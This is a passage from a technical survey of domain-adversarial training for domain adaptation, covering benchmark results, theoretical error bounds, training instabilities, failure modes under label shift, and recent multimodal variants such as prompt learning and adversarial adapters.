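| MNIST to MNIST-M | 52.3 | 76.7 | 96.0 |
| Synthetic numbers to SVHN | 86.7 | 91.1 | 92.2 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 54.9 | 73.9 | 99.4 |
| MNIST to SVHN | about 25 | no improvement | 92.2 |
| Synthetic signs to GTSRB | 79.0 | 88.7 | 99.8 |
| Office, Amazon to webcam | 64.2 | 73.0 | not reported |
| Office, DSLR to webcam | 96.1 | 96.4 | not reported |
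| Office, webcam to DSLR | 97.8 | 99.2 | not reported |

Adaptation closed 80% of the accuracy gap between source-only and target-trained models for synthetic numbers, 56% for MNIST-M, 46% for traffic signs and 43% for SVHN to MNIST. The paper reports 52.9% for MNIST-M, which does not match the accuracies it lists. On Office, the only large gain was for the pair with the largest shift.

Domain-adversarial training worked from SVHN to MNIST but failed from MNIST to SVHN. A network trained on SVHN, the more varied set, already gave digits from the two sets overlapping features, while a network trained on MNIST kept them well apart. Ganin and colleagues think this probably explains the difference in results. The method may need some overlap to start with.

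These results vary a good deal with the details of training. In the earlier paper by Ganin and Lempitsky, the source-only network scored 74.0% on the traffic signs instead of 79.0%, while the adapted one again scored 88.7%, so the gain was about 15 points rather than about 10. For text, the average gain over 12 pairs of product categories was only 0.2 points, from 76.1% without the discriminator to 76.3% with it. Later comparisons with well-tuned ordinary training were less favourable to the method.

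### Several source domains

A user may have labelled photographs, paintings and cartoons as well as unlabelled sketches. The simplest approach is to pool the labelled images and train one discriminator to separate them from the sketches, but this can lower accuracy. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested it in *Multiple Source Domain Adaptation with Adversarial Learning*, using three digit datasets as sources and MNIST as the target. Ordinary training on the pooled sources gave 93.8% accuracy, and adding a single discriminator reduced this to 92.5%.

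Their own method, which reached 97.9%, trains a separate discriminator to tell each source from the target. For each source i, it computes a score sᵢ, the label error minus the discriminator's error. The score is high if the model classifies that source badly or if the source is easy to tell from the target. Each source's gradient is then weighted in proportion to exp(sᵢ), so the sources with the highest scores have the most influence.

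Adding more source domains can increase the error on the target. When Zhao and colleagues counted vehicles in unlabelled pictures from a traffic camera, the average error fell from 1.71 to 1.19 vehicles per picture as they went from two to five labelled source cameras, but rose to 1.30 with seven. They had added the cameras in order from most to least similar to the target, as measured by proxy distance.

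Without any target data, the discriminator can only compare the sources with each other. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, analyse the usual form of this method, which Matsuura and Harada had proposed. The discriminator has one output for each of the K source domains, and the domain loss for an image from domain j is

L_d = −ln D_j(φ(x)),

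where D_j is the probability that the discriminator gives to domain j. The rest of the objective stays the same, except that every image now has a class label and contributes to L_y. In the code, a batch from each source replaces the source and target batches. If the features contain no information about the domain, the best possible discriminator gives each of K equally common domains the probability 1/K, so the loss is ln K, or 1.10 for three domains.

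The original bound no longer justifies this procedure, because it contains the distance between source and target, and training now reduces the distances between sources. Sicilia and colleagues adapted a bound by Albuquerque and colleagues that contains both:

err_q(h) ≤ Σᵢ αᵢ errᵢ(h) + ½ min_{s∈O} d(s, q) + ½ max_{i,j} d(pᵢ, pⱼ) + J̄.

The αᵢ are fixed weights that sum to 1, and J̄ is the weighted average of the joint errors for each source paired with the target. O is a set of distributions near the sources, such as all their mixtures. The bound is small if some member of O is close to the target and the sources are close to each other.

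These two aims can conflict. As training brings the sources together, O may shrink, and its nearest member may then be further from the sketches. For example, if photographs, paintings and cartoons differed mainly in colour, the feature extractor would learn to ignore colour, but nothing in the objective would make it ignore the white paper and thin lines of a sketch. Sicilia and colleagues therefore add a step that keeps the sources diverse during training.

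Domain-adversarial training has a similar limit when a class is missing from one domain. Yu and Sakuma (2024), in *Zero-shot domain adaptation based on dual-level mix and contrast*, consider two hospitals that both have images of a common disease, while only one has images of a rare disease. A discriminator can compare the hospitals only on images of the common disease. Even if the hospital can't be identified from the features of those images, it may still be identifiable from the features of the rare-disease images.

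### Problems during training

A discriminator that is too weak misses differences between the domains. Suppose that a feature f is −1 for photographs of dogs, +1 for photographs of cats, and 0 for all sketches, so its average is 0 in both domains. A discriminator of the form σ(uf + v), trained on equal numbers of dogs and cats and equal numbers of photographs and sketches, ends up with u = v = 0. It gives every image a probability of one half and sends no gradient to the features. A slightly larger network could separate the domains perfectly by the absolute value of f. The domain difference also affects classification, because a label predictor with its boundary at 0 does no better than chance on the sketches.

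Ganin and Lempitsky note that the discriminator should be able to represent every disagreement between two label predictors, as the HΔH-divergence requires. They suggest, for example, joining two copies of the label predictor and adding a small network that detects when their answers differ. In their experiments, they instead used a plain network whose design they describe as somewhat arbitrary.

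A discriminator that is too confident causes the opposite problem. In the worked example, suppose it gives "sketch" the probability σ(10 − 20f). Its predictions for both images are then almost certain, and the gradient for each feature shrinks by a factor of about 400, from 0.378 to 0.0009. The features almost stop moving, although the domains are still easy to separate.

Ganin and Lempitsky describe a remedy from generative adversarial networks, swapping the domain labels when updating the features. The extractor then minimizes −ln D(φ(x)) for photographs instead of maximizing −ln(1 − D(φ(x))). In the example, this raises the photograph's gradient to about 20. Ganin and Lempitsky expected stronger gradients early in training but saw no significant improvement in their experiments.

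Features can also fool the current discriminator without becoming more alike. If b in the worked example overshoots from 0.5 to −0.5, the photograph's feature becomes 0 and the sketch's becomes 1. The old discriminator now misclassifies both, and its loss rises from 0.95 to 1.95. But the features are as far apart as before, and a new discriminator could still separate them. A domain loss above 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39, the value for a discriminator that always outputs one half, is therefore a warning sign of this problem.

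The old discriminator will learn the new arrangement, after which the features may swap again. This can lead to oscillation. To see how, leave out the label loss, let photographs have the feature b and sketches −b, and let the discriminator be σ(uf). Near b = u = 0, where the domains are identical, the updates with λ = 1 are approximately

u ← u − μb and b ← b + μu.

After each step, u² + b² is (1 + μ²) times its previous value. The two weights spiral slowly away from the solution. With μ = 0.1, one turn takes about 63 steps and increases the distance from the solution by more than a third. Smaller steps slow the spiral, and a strong enough penalty on large values of u turns it inwards.

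This example shows that gradient descent with Ganin and Lempitsky's layer need not converge to a saddle point, although they write that it does. Sicilia and colleagues prove that a suitable gradient step reduces the distance between two domains, and they use the proof to justify lowering the learning rate over time. However, their proof assumes that each step minimizes a fixed, smooth measure of the distance, which a discriminator that is still learning does not provide.

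The discriminator's error during training is therefore an unreliable measure of success. Ganin and Lempitsky found that adaptation generally worked better when the source error was low and the discriminator's error was high, but a weak or outdated discriminator also has a high error. A better test is to freeze the features after training and train a new discriminator on them. Ganin and colleagues did this for the product reviews, training linear classifiers on half of the features and testing them on the other half, and found clearly lower proxy distances than for an ordinary network. A linear classifier cannot fully separate some patterns, such as photographs at −1 and +1 with sketches at 0, so a thorough check would also use a larger network.

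## When matching features across domains fails

Domain-adversarial training lowers the source error and the distance between the domains, which are two of the three terms in the adaptation bound. It can also raise the third term, J (the lowest total error of any single classifier on both domains), and this can go unnoticed because measuring J requires target labels. A classifier can then label every source photograph correctly, using features that contain no information about the domain, and still mislabel the target sketches.

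### Identical features with opposite labels

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example in which each input is a single number x. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 0 up to −½ and label 1 above it. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 from 3/2 up. A classifier that outputs 1 exactly when x is between −½ and 3/2 makes no mistakes in either domain, so J is 0.

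Now let the feature extractor move both intervals to the same place:

φ(x) = x + 1 if x ≤ 0, and φ(x) = x − 1 if x > 0.

The features of both domains lie evenly between 0 and 1, so no discriminator can do better than guessing. But the labels now contradict each other. The source input −0.25 has label 1 and the feature 0.75. The target input 1.75 has label 0 and the same feature, 0.75. Above ½, every source label is 1 and every target label is 0, and below ½ it is the other way round. Whatever a classifier answers for a given feature, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other. Every classifier on these features therefore has

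err_p + err_q = 1.

A classifier with no source error gets every target input wrong. J has risen from 0 to 1, and the adaptation bound guarantees only that the target error is at most 100%.

Good features exist for the same problem. With φ(x) = |x − ½|, both domains are spread evenly between ½ and 3/2, and in both the label is 1 when φ(x) < 1 and 0 when φ(x) > 1. These features also give zero source error and zero distance between the domains, so the objective of domain-adversarial training has the same value for the good and bad features. Which ones the network learns depends on its architecture and starting weights. In the running example, the bad features would swap dogs and cats among the sketches, as blurring did earlier.

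Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound without J. The target error is at most the source error, plus a distance between the feature distributions, plus

min( E_p|f_p − f_q|, E_q|f_p − f_q| ),

where f_p and f_q give the correct label for each feature in the source and the target. In the bad feature space this last term is 1. Nobody can measure it without target labels either, but it is easier to interpret than J: it is small when images with the same feature have the same label in both domains.

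### Giving the discriminator the predicted class

One response is to match the features class by class. *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed conditional domain-adversarial networks (CDAN), in which the discriminator receives the outer product f ⊗ g of the feature f and the predicted class probabilities g. This product contains every component of f multiplied by every component of g.

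For example, the weak discriminator from the previous section, σ(uf + v), could not separate photographs with features −1 and +1 from sketches at 0. Suppose the label predictor gives one class nearly all the probability for each photograph but splits it about evenly between the classes for each sketch.

| Image | f | g (dog, cat) | f ⊗ g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | −1 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
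| Photograph of a cat | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Sketch | 0 | (½, ½) | (0, 0) |

The second component of f ⊗ g minus the first is 1 for every photograph and 0 for every sketch, so an equally simple discriminator now separates the domains perfectly and sends a useful gradient to the features. Appending g to f would not work, because the photographs would then average (0, ½, ½), the same as a sketch.

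CDAN therefore helps when the features form clusters, one per class, and a limited discriminator fails to detect that the clusters do not match. It does not solve the problem of the two intervals, because the network computes g from f. If f has the same distribution in both domains, f ⊗ g does too.

CDAN also needs mostly correct predictions on the target. If the label predictor labels a sketch of a dog as a cat, the discriminator compares it with photographs of cats, and training pushes its feature further towards theirs. Long and colleagues reduce this risk by giving uncertain predictions less weight. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026), which applies CDAN to quantum data, gives the weight as 1 + e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the predicted probabilities. With two classes, the weight only falls from 2 for a certain prediction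 to 1.5 for an undecided one, and a confident mistake still has full weight.

Text can supply some of the missing information about which sketches belong with which photographs. In *SPACE*, Manesco, Jodas and colleagues (2026) take CLIP's vectors for descriptions of the classes, compute the main directions of these vectors, and project the features of both domains onto those directions. The descriptions then serve as fixed reference points for each class. This works only if CLIP already places a sketch of a dog closer to the description of a dog than to one of a cat.

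### Different class proportions

When class proportions differ between domains, perfectly matching the features forces the classifier to make mistakes. Suppose half of the photographs show dogs and half show cats, while 90% of the sketches show dogs. If the features have identical distributions in both domains and the classifier makes no mistakes on photographs, it will label half of the sketches as dogs. It will therefore mislabel at least 40% of the sketches.

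The classifier labels 50% of the photographs "dog". Since the features have the same distribution, it also labels 50% of the sketches "dog". But 90% of the sketches show dogs, so at least 40% of all sketches are dogs mislabeled as "cat". Its accuracy is therefore at most 60%, while labeling every sketch "dog" would give 90%. In *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019) prove more generally that, for two classes under these conditions, the target error is at least the difference between the two domains' shares of either class.

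Zhao and colleagues give a lower bound that also covers imperfect matching and imperfect source accuracy:

err_p + err_q ≥ ½ (√JS_labels − √JS_features)².

JS_labels is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the class proportions of the two domains, and JS_features is the divergence between their feature distributions. Both use logarithms to base 2, so they lie between 0 and 1. The bound applies when JS_labels is at least as large as JS_features. It follows because a classifier computes its predictions from the features, so the predictions cannot differ between domains more than the features do. If the true class proportions differ more than the features do, the classifier must make mistakes in at least one domain.

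For proportions of 50/50 and 90/10, JS_labels is 0.147. With identical features, the bound gives a total error of at least 0.147/2, or 7.3%, which is much weaker than the 40% from direct counting. The bound can even be 0 when the total error is 1, as in the example with the two intervals, where both domains have equal numbers of each label. It is mainly useful for showing that the conflict is general. Zhao and colleagues prove that the conflict remains even with separate feature extractors for the two domains.

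They also trained a DANN on pairs of digit datasets with different class proportions. Target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept rising. They did not vary the proportions, so something else may have contributed to the decline. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, isolated the effect by using MNIST digits for both domains and removing digit classes from the target one at a time. Ordinary training on the source should do well here, because the target contains nothing new. The DANN's error grew steadily as they removed more classes. When the target was MNIST-M, the digits on photographic backgrounds, the DANN beat ordinary training while few classes were missing but lost this advantage as more were removed.

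### Relaxed matching and reweighting

Wu and colleagues propose a weaker requirement than identical distributions. No feature z may be more than 1 + β times as common in the target as in the source:

q(z)/p(z) ≤ 1 + β.

In the example, dog features are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as common among the sketches, so β = 0.8 allows a perfect classifier. However, relaxed matching can make the error rate higher on the sketches than on the photographs. If the classifier errs on 5% of the photographs and all of these errors fall on features that are 1.8 times as common among sketches, it errs on 9% of the sketches. Relaxed matching also does not determine which class of sketches is matched with which class of photographs. Wu and colleagues write that this problem affects every domain-adversarial method they know of, and that it is still an open question how to guarantee the right match.

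Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, instead correct for the class proportions. Their goal is generalized label shift, which means that the features have the same distribution within each class:

p(φ(x) | y) = q(φ(x) | y) for every class y.

Ordinary label shift assumes that the images in each class have the same distribution in both domains, which is clearly false for photographs and sketches of dogs. Generalized label shift assumes this only of the features, and allows dogs to be more common in one domain. If it holds, the total error across the two domains, err_p + err_q, is at most twice the highest source error on any class. For example, if a classifier errs on at most 3% of the photographs in each class, its total error is at most 6%.

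To reach this goal, they give each source image the weight r_y = q(y)/p(y) in the discriminator's loss. In the example, the weights are 1.8 for dog photographs and 0.2 for cat photographs. The weighted photographs are then 90% dogs, like the sketches, so matching no longer forces any mistakes.

The target proportions q(y) are unknown, but a classifier's known mistakes on the source make it possible to estimate the weights. Suppose the classifier recognizes 90% of the dogs and 80% of the cats in photographs. As shares of all photographs, 45% are dogs called "dog" and 10% are cats called "dog". If generalized label shift holds, the classifier makes the same kinds of mistakes on sketches, and the shares of "dog" and "cat" answers there are

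0.45 r_dog + 0.10 r_cat and 0.05 r_dog + 0.40 r_cat.

If the classifier calls 83% of the sketches "dog" and 17% "cat", the solution is r_dog = 1.8 and r_cat = 0.2, so the true share of dogs is 90%. Tachet des Combes and colleagues repeat this estimate after each pass through the data. They use a constrained least-squares fit because solving the equations exactly is unstable with limited data. They then average each new estimate with the previous weights.

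The estimate relies on the same condition that training is supposed to produce. Suppose unweighted training has already matched the features perfectly, and the classifier is right on all photographs and calls half the sketches "dog". The equations become 0.5 r_dog = 0.5 and 0.5 r_cat = 0.5, so both weights are 1 and the method detects no difference in proportions. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that the estimated weights are stable once training has converged, but not that they are correct. Starting the estimates before the features have settled on a bad match presumably helps. The method also requires that every target class occurs in the source, that the classes form separate clusters in the feature space, and that the target images fall in the right clusters.

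Reweighting works well when class proportions differ between domains. Tachet des Combes and colleagues created 100 digit tasks by removing classes from one domain, and the reweighted version of DANN beat the original on all of them, usually by more when the proportions differed more. In another test, they kept only 30% of the source images in half of the digit classes. DANN reached 83.2% accuracy. Using the true weights only in the discriminator's loss raised this to 94.4%, while using them only in the label loss gave 84.5%. The drop in accuracy therefore came mainly from the matching rather than the shortage of training examples. CDAN also needs the correction because the same lower bound applies to it, although it gained less from reweighting.

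Matching the distribution of features within each class across training domains can still fail in domain generalization, where no target images are available. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) gives two counterexamples in which these distributions match across all training domains, but the resulting classifier does not generalize to a new domain.

### Missing overlap and lost information

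Johansson and colleagues examine what happens when the source does not cover the target. If every kind of target image also occurs in the source, and the labelling rule is the same, reweighting the source images is enough without matching features. But photographs and sketches hardly overlap, so a network has to discard some of their differences before it can apply the same rule to both.

Discarding information can change the rule. The probability of label y for a feature z in the target is

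q(y | z) = average of p(y | x) over the target images x with φ(x) = z.

The source probability p(y | z) is the same average over source images. Even if every image has the same label in both domains, the label probabilities for a feature can differ, because the images that share that feature can differ between domains. Only an invertible φ, which never gives two images the same feature, is guaranteed to prevent this. But it also discards no information, so it cannot make photographs and sketches overlap.

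Whether discarding texture helps a classifier depends on the classes it must distinguish. The outline of the head is often enough to tell dogs from cats, so discarding the texture of fur and paper brings photographs and sketches closer together and removes little that the classifier needs. Jaguars and leopards are harder to tell apart by shape, although jaguars tend to be stockier. The rosettes on a jaguar's coat usually contain small spots, which a careful artist will draw, while a leopard's usually do not, so discarding texture would remove a useful cue.

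Suppose that in the photographs, coat pattern and build each identify the species perfectly. The sketches come from a caricaturist who draws the pattern correctly but makes half of the animals of each species stocky and half slim. If both species are equally common, half of the animals are stocky in both domains, so build does not reveal the domain. The pattern might, because pencil lines do not look like fur. A network that keeps only the build has no source error and reveals nothing about the domain, but it misclassifies half of the sketches. A network that keeps the pattern could classify every sketch correctly, but the discriminator penalizes it for any remaining difference between pencil lines and fur. In this case, the domain-adversarial objective is lower for the features that classify sketches less accurately.

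The loss of the pattern is invisible on photographs because the build replaces it there. If the classifier had needed the pattern for photographs too, the label loss would have kept it. Johansson and colleagues make this distinction in a bound with three terms:

err_q ≤ (weighted source error) + (lack of support) + η.

The weights in the first term are q(z)/p(z) where source features are common enough, and 1 elsewhere. The second term measures how much of the target lies where source features are scarce. It can be zero even when the class proportions differ, so it does not penalize the extra dogs in the previous example. The last term, η, is the part of the target error that arises because features relate to labels differently in the two domains. It is zero if φ is invertible or if the information φ discards matters equally in both domains. Otherwise, measuring it requires target labels.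 Johansson and colleagues suggest limiting what φ discards with a reconstruction loss, which trains the network to recover the image from its features. This presumably also keeps some useless details of the domain.

Their digit experiments suggest that a DANN can do badly even when its features retain the information needed to tell the digits apart. They froze the features of the trained DANNs and fitted a new label predictor to them using target labels. The new predictor did almost as well as a network trained entirely on labelled target data, even where the DANN itself did badly. The DANN's own label predictor, which had learned from the source, assigned the wrong digits to the target features.

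### The trade-off between invariance and adaptability

The conflict between hiding the domain and keeping useful information follows directly from the definitions in the adaptation bound. Bouvier, Very and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Domain Adaptation*, compare a feature extractor φ with a richer one, ψ, where richer means that every classifier available on φ's features is also available on ψ's. Then

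d(φ) ≤ d(ψ), but J(ψ) ≤ J(φ).

Removing information leaves fewer classifiers to choose from, so d, which is a maximum over classifiers, cannot rise, and J, which is a minimum over them, cannot fall.

In the example with the two intervals, the domains are fully separate at first, so ½d is 1 and J is 0. After the bad map, ½d is 0 and J is 1. The bound on the target error is the source error plus 1 in both cases. Training has only moved the 1 from ½d, which can be measured during training, to J, which cannot. Bouvier and colleagues conclude that matching helps only if the gain in invariance exceeds the loss in adaptability, which nobody can guarantee without target labels.

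Some evidence of this loss comes from trained networks. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) describes an analysis that split the features into directions by how much they vary. Only the directions that varied most tended to transfer between domains, and domain-adversarial training could suppress the others too strongly, removing information that separates the classes. One remedy, batch spectral penalization, shrinks the directions that vary most so that the others have more influence. This relies on the other directions containing useful class information and not just differences between the domains.

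Good features do not have to hide the domain. Suppose the first component of each image's feature is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and the second is +1 for photographs and −1 for sketches. A discriminator can identify the domain perfectly from the second component, while a classifier that uses only the first is correct in both domains. Bouvier and colleagues found something similar when they used target labels to train features for a low J. The classes formed separate clusters, but the domains remained distinguishable within each cluster.

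Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) show in *Connect, Not Collapse* that networks can learn such features without target labels. They first trained an encoder on unlabelled images from both domains to give altered copies of the same image similar features, then trained the classifier on labelled source images. This was competitive with strong domain-adversarial methods. On DomainNet, a classifier that distinguished between domains within a class erred on 7.5% of images with these features, 13.6% with DANN's and 4.6% with CLIP's. CLIP's usefulness on sketches therefore does not come from making their features indistinguishable from those of other domains.

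Their explanation depends on the image augmentations. Cropping and removing colour can make a photograph of a clock look a little like a sketch of a clock, or like a photograph of a butterfly, but rarely like a sketch of a butterfly. If augmentation is less likely to change both class and domain than to change either one alone, the encoder learns to represent class and domain along different directions. When Shen and colleagues chose pretraining images that weakened this condition, target accuracy was 4 to 16 points lower than with random subsets of the same size. The method therefore needs augmentations that make photographs and sketches of the same class look more alike, which is a strong requirement when the domains look very different.

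### Keeping features close to the pretrained ones

A pretrained encoder may already contain information that the source labels do not require but the target does, such as the coat pattern in the jaguar example. Fine-tuning on photographs gives the network no reason to keep it, and a discriminator may give it a reason to discard it. Cha, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization by Mutual-Information Regularization with Pre-trained Models*, add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained features. For a feature z and its pretrained value z⁰, the penalty is

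λ Σⱼ [ ln sⱼ + (z⁰ⱼ − zⱼ)²/sⱼ ],

averaged over the training images. The network learns the variances sⱼ, so it can allow larger changes in some components than in others, at the cost of a larger ln sⱼ. The method applies the penalty at several layers and uses no discriminator. It raised the average accuracy of a fine-tuned CLIP model on five datasets from 61.1% to 73.7%, but that of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 only from 64.2% to 65.9%.

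Cha and colleagues justify the penalty by imagining an ideal encoder that works in every domain and assuming that the pretrained encoder is close to it. Their derivation includes the distance between the two as an error term that fine-tuning cannot reduce. The larger gain for CLIP fits this assumption, since CLIP was trained on far more varied images, but the gain may also be larger because ordinary fine-tuning had damaged CLIP more. *Prompt Tuning for CLIP on the Pretrained Manifold* (2026) applies the same idea while freezing CLIP and learning only a few input vectors. It finds that even this can move the features away from the pretrained ones when labels are scarce, so it constrains the features.

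Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, tested when this assumption fails. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between each target image's CLIP vector and the text vector of its correct class. They then fine-tuned on other domains and compared accuracy across these scores. Accuracy was close to perfect for images with high scores and could be almost zero for those with low scores. The presence of similar images in the pretraining data was a much weaker predictor of accuracy. All the methods they tested, including recent ones that stay close to the pretrained model, did poorly on the low-scoring images. Staying close to CLIP can preserve its existing match between sketches of dogs and the word "dog", but it helps little with sketches for which pretraining never produced that match.

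## Domain-adversarial training in multimodal models

In a multimodal model, a domain discriminator can help train the text prompt of a contrastive model, correct the visual tokens of a generative one, or align several streams of sensor data. Recent methods for prompts and visual tokens freeze the pretrained weights and train only a small set of added parameters. Freezing the weights protects what the model learned in pretraining but limits what the adversarial signal can change.

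### Learned text prompts

CLIP's class vectors come from text, so a developer can adapt its classifier by training only the prompt. Context Optimization (CoOp), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces prompt words such as "a photo of a" with a series of learned vectors, called the context. The text encoder turns the context and the class name that follows it into the vector for that class. Training adjusts only the context, using a few labelled images per class.

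CoOp does nothing to discourage a context that suits only the training domains. Khoee, Yu and Feldt (2026), in *Domain-Invariant Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, add gradient reversal to it and call the result DiCoOp. Each training image goes through the model twice:

- In the class pass, the context precedes each class name, such as "dog" or "cat". CLIP compares the image with these texts, and ordinary gradients make the correct class more probable.
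- In the domain pass, the same context precedes the name of each source domain, such as "painting" or "clipart". CLIP again compares the image with the texts, but reversed gradients make the correct domain less probable.

With v for the context, the objective to minimize is

L(v) = L_class(v) − λ L_domain(v),

where each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. The finished model uses only the class pass.

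Khoee and colleagues tried three layouts of a context with 16 vectors. In the shared layout, all 16 receive both the class gradient and the reversed domain gradient. The other two layouts reserve eight vectors for each gradient and differ only in which group comes first. All 16 vectors stay in the prompt at test time.

They tested the layouts on Mini-DomainNet, which has 126 classes in four domains. Each model was trained on 16 images per class from each of three domains, and the table gives its percentage accuracy on the fourth.

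| Prompt | Clip art | Paintings | Sketches | Photographs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 83.5 | 80.3 | 76.6 | 88.7 | 82.27 |
| DiCoOp, shared | 83.8 | 81.9 | 78.6 | 89.7 | 83.5 |
| DiCoOp, domain vectors first | 83.9 | 83.2 | 79.8 | 91.1 | 84.5 |
| DiCoOp, class vectors first | 84.1 | 82.7 | 80.0 | 91.2 | 84.5 |

The gain is largest for sketches, at up to 3.4 points, and smallest for clip art. On PACS, with a smaller encoder and 1 to 16 images per class, the split layouts also generally beat CoOp, but the shared layout sometimes did worse. Khoee and colleagues suggest that shared vectors do not separate class and domain information well.

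DiCoOp changes only the text vectors, so it does not make the image features invariant. The image encoder is frozen, so a sketch has the same vector before and after training, and a new discriminator could identify its domain just as easily.

Changing the text vectors alone can correct a mistake. Suppose an image vector has one component for shape and one for style, and CLIP classifies the image as "dog" rather than "cat" when the vector's inner product with t_dog − t_cat is positive. If that difference is (1, 0.5), a sketch of a dog at (0.4, −1) scores 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so CLIP classifies it as "cat". If a new context changes the difference to (1, 0), the same sketch scores 0.4 and CLIP classifies it as "dog".

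DiCoOp encourages such a change only indirectly. The domain pass acts on the texts for "painting" and "clipart", while classification depends on the texts for "dog" and "cat". The two sets of texts share a context, but the objective does not force t_dog − t_cat to lose its style component.

Unlike in a DANN, there is also no discriminator that learns to counter the changes. Only the context vectors are trained, and frozen CLIP takes the discriminator's place. With three source domains, a context that gives the correct domain a probability of 0.01 scores better on the objective than one that gives each domain 1/3, although a prompt that is reliably wrong about the domain still carries information about it.

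The study compares DiCoOp only with CoOp, so it does not show whether DiCoOp beats unmodified CLIP. This matters because CoOp sometimes does worse than CLIP. *Reasoning-Driven Multimodal LLMs for Domain Generalization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that CoOp scored 77.6% on VLCS, a dataset of photographs from four sources, while CLIP scored 81.7%. CoOp did better than CLIP on Terra Incognita, a dataset of wild animal photographs taken by automatic cameras at different locations, scoring 48.8% against 33.4%.

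The split layouts also fit only eight vectors to the class labels, while CoOp fits 16. With so few training images, fitting fewer vectors could reduce overfitting, regardless of any domain training. A CoOp prompt with eight trained and eight fixed vectors would have tested this. The shared layout, which gained 1.2 points, comes closer to isolating the effect of gradient reversal.

### Corrected visual tokens

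Corrupting an image changes each of its visual tokens differently, so a single correction shared by all the tokens cannot repair them. A better prompt cannot repair them either. *Robust Vision-Language Models via Manifold-Adversarial Adapters* (Li, Xiao et al., ICML 2026) presents a method that learns token-specific corrections. It inserts small trainable modules, called adapters, into every layer of a frozen image encoder, and each adapter adds a correction to the tokens that pass through it. The connector and the language model also stay frozen.

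Training such a module to minimize the squared distance between the features of a corrupted image and those of its clean original can reduce that distance but lower the model's scores. Li and colleagues found this when they trained on 75,000 pairs of clean and degraded images, using full fine-tuning, low-rank weight updates (LoRA) and two types of adapter. Full fine-tuning and LoRA, which change the encoder's own processing, could do severe damage. The method had seemed promising because, in a test with photographs, stronger corruption produced both a larger distance and lower accuracy.

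Minimising squared error can cause this. Suppose blur has made it impossible to tell whether a token had the value −1, for fur, or +1, for grass. Predicting 0 gives the smallest expected squared error, which is 1. Guessing −1 or +1 at random gives an error of 0 half the time and 4 half the time, for an average of 2. Training therefore favours 0, although no clean token has that value and the language model has never learned to interpret it. Li and colleagues use the term "semantic misalignment gap" for this kind of failure, in which the features are closer to their clean values but outside the range that the language model can use.

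Their remedy is a discriminator that learns to distinguish clean tokens from corrected ones. In the example, it would quickly learn to recognize 0 as a corrected token. The adapters therefore minimize

L_distance + λ L_adversarial,

where the adversarial term is small when corrected tokens pass for clean ones. The distance term is still needed, because the discriminator alone would accept a grass value where the clean token had fur. When the two values are equally likely, neither term can tell which is right, so the missing information has to come from the rest of the picture.

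The adapters can use some of that context. Each one has three branches: attention within a local window, a small network that adjusts the features' statistics, and max-pooling over nearby values. The branches start with no effect, so training begins from the original encoder's behaviour. The training images include ordinary pictures and text-heavy ones. Some are damaged only on particular objects, which an image-segmentation model located.

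On the damaged images in R-Bench, the method raised the score from 58.79 to 59.39 out of 100. Ablations support the view that the discriminator helps. Training with squared distance alone scored lower than the unmodified model. An adapter with only the small network and the discriminator reached 59.19, which is 0.40 of the 0.60-point gain. Removing the adversarial term from the full method lowered scores on both damaged and undamaged images.

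The feature measurements fit the proposed explanation. Training on distance alone brought each token closer to its clean version but moved the distribution of tokens further from the clean distribution. The full method brought the distributions closer together on all three of Li and colleagues' measures.

A gain of 0.60 points is small, but R-Bench may have left little room for improvement, because the simple adapter scored 60.12 on the undamaged images, less than a point above its score on the damaged ones. Testing the method on the changes that lower models' scores by 20 or 30 points, such as elastic distortion, would show how much of a larger loss it can recover.

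Like squared distance, restoring the image before it reached the encoder did badly in these experiments. It lowered scores and took nearly a second per image, about five times as long as the unmodified model, while the adapters add 17 milliseconds. Bhutani and colleagues had more success with restoration, in a test that somewhat favoured it. A general set of damaged images is harder, because a restorer can add false textures to a picture that the model already handled well enough.

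A DANN passes both domains through the same changing encoder, so their features can converge on values that are useless for the task. This method instead takes the clean features from the original encoder, which stays fixed, and moves only the corrupted features towards them. The language model can already use these clean features. The distance term also replaces the label loss, so the adapters can learn from unlabelled images.

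This fixed goal requires pairs of clean and corrupted images, so the method suits blur and noise but not pencil sketches, which have no matching photographs.

### One discriminator for each sensor stream

Systems that recognize actions in video often combine several streams of data, and a new environment may affect each stream differently. A new kitchen, for example, changes the colours of the worktops and cupboards much more than the motion of cutting. In *Multi-Modal Domain Adaptation for Fine-Grained Action Recognition*, Munro and Damen (2020) used colour frames and optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. Their data came from EPIC-Kitchens, a collection of first-person cooking videos. They treated three kitchens as separate domains, and their system had to recognize eight actions, such as cutting and pouring.

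MM-SADA uses labelled videos from one kitchen and unlabelled videos from another. It processes colour frames and motion in separate streams, each with its own encoder, classifier and domain discriminator, and adds the class scores of the two streams. A single discriminator for both streams could identify the kitchen from the colour frames without using the motion. Suppose it gives the correct kitchen a probability of 0.99 because of the frames. The gradient that reaches the motion features is then 0.01 times the discriminator's weight on them. If a separate motion discriminator gives the correct kitchen a probability of 0.6, the gradient is 0.4 times its weight, which is 40 times as large if the weights are equal.

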